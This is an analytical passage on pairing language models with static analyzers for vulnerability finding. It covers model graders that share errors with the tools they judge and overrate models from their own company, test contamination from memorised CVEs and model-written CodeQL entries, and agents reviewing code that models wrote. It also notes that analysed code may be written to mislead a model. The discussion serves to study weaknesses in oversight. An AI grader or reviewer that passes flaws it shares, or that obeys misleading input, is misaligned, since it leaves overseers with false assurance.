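In all three studies, the triage model sorted alerts from an analyzer whose rules it hadn't written, so the results don't show how much worse triage becomes when one model does both jobs. To measure that, researchers could have two models each write a specification and then each filter the alerts from both specifications. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) more broadly criticizes research on combining language models with analyzers for measuring the final result without isolating how a model treats incorrect evidence from the analyzer.

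### Models as graders

Model graders can make an analysis look better than it is. Suppose a filter keeps 50 alerts, of which 30 are real. An independent grader that misjudges 10% of alerts would accept 27 of the real ones and two of the false ones, giving a measured precision of 58%, close to the true 60%. A grader that makes exactly the same errors as the filter would accept all 50, giving a measured precision of 100%.

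Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A model grader could therefore hide a new tool's improvements.

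Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of grader and model against human-verified answers. The project-scale comparison of IRIS with coding agents came fairly close to doing this. Codex was both one of the tools compared and the main grader, but the researchers checked a large sample of its verdicts. Nobody reported a similar check of OSS-Fuzz-Gen's crash-checking agent.

### Tests that the model has already read

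Training data can inflate results in a similar way. A model that has memorized a published vulnerability can label its source and sink correctly without understanding the code. QLCoder compared CVEs from before and after its model's training cutoff, but the sample was too small to show how much this matters. Tencent's code was private, so memorization probably wasn't much of a problem there. LLM4PFA lost a larger share of real bugs on that code than in the earlier study, but the models and types of bugs also differed.

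Specification entries can also leak into training data. CodeQL's entries are public, and GitHub now includes some that language models wrote. If a later model learns these, a test of how many CodeQL entries it can reproduce would reward it for repeating an earlier model's mistakes. CodeQL records where each entry came from, so testers should be able to leave out the model-written ones, provided that people keep the record accurate.

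### When models also write the code

Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which draws on the IPO filing by Claude's developer, Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. The code presumably includes software that runs Claude for customers, so language models now largely write some of the programs that call them. The 90% figure does not show how people or other models review the code, which matters more for shared errors.

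*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers but acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerabilities it tends to write. It recommends requiring unanimous approval from several agents, potentially based on different models, so that a change is blocked if at least one of them recognizes a flaw. But if the agents' errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently.

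Writing specifications for model-written code might be easier in one respect, since models tend to choose conventional names and comment heavily. But names and comments show only what the author intended, and a helper called `make_safe` may not make its input safe. The code and documentation under analysis are also input to the model, and someone may have written them to mislead it.

### What an outside check can settle

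One reply is that the loop is harmless if something other than a model makes the final decision. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real, whichever model found it, and so does a crash that researchers can reproduce with a library's own tools. Kishor and colleagues' checker can prove a flow summary sound without relying on the model that wrote it.

Outside checks help with false alerts, but most need a finding to work on. Nobody writes an exploit for a path the analyzer never reported, so this kind of check can't reveal a missing sink. Amazon's checker is an exception because it examines the flows a summary leaves out, but it doesn't cover source and sink labels.

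A model may also define the problem that an outside tool checks. In LLM4PFA, Z3 solves the constraints correctly, but the model writes them. LLM4PFA lost at least one real bug because it extracted the path conditions incorrectly. An automatic check of an exploit likewise depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, and many of LLMVD.js's exploits were wrong on this point.

Inspecting a random sample of the functions a model left unlabeled is an inefficient way to find omissions, because real sources and sinks are rare. If a model missed 11 of the 84 in Artemis's list, a reviewer who checked 300 of the roughly 7,300 unlabeled functions would have only about a 36% chance of seeing any of the 11. Known vulnerabilities are a more efficient test, because each one points to a source and a sink that the specification should contain, but they can't reveal a sink that nobody has exploited or reported.
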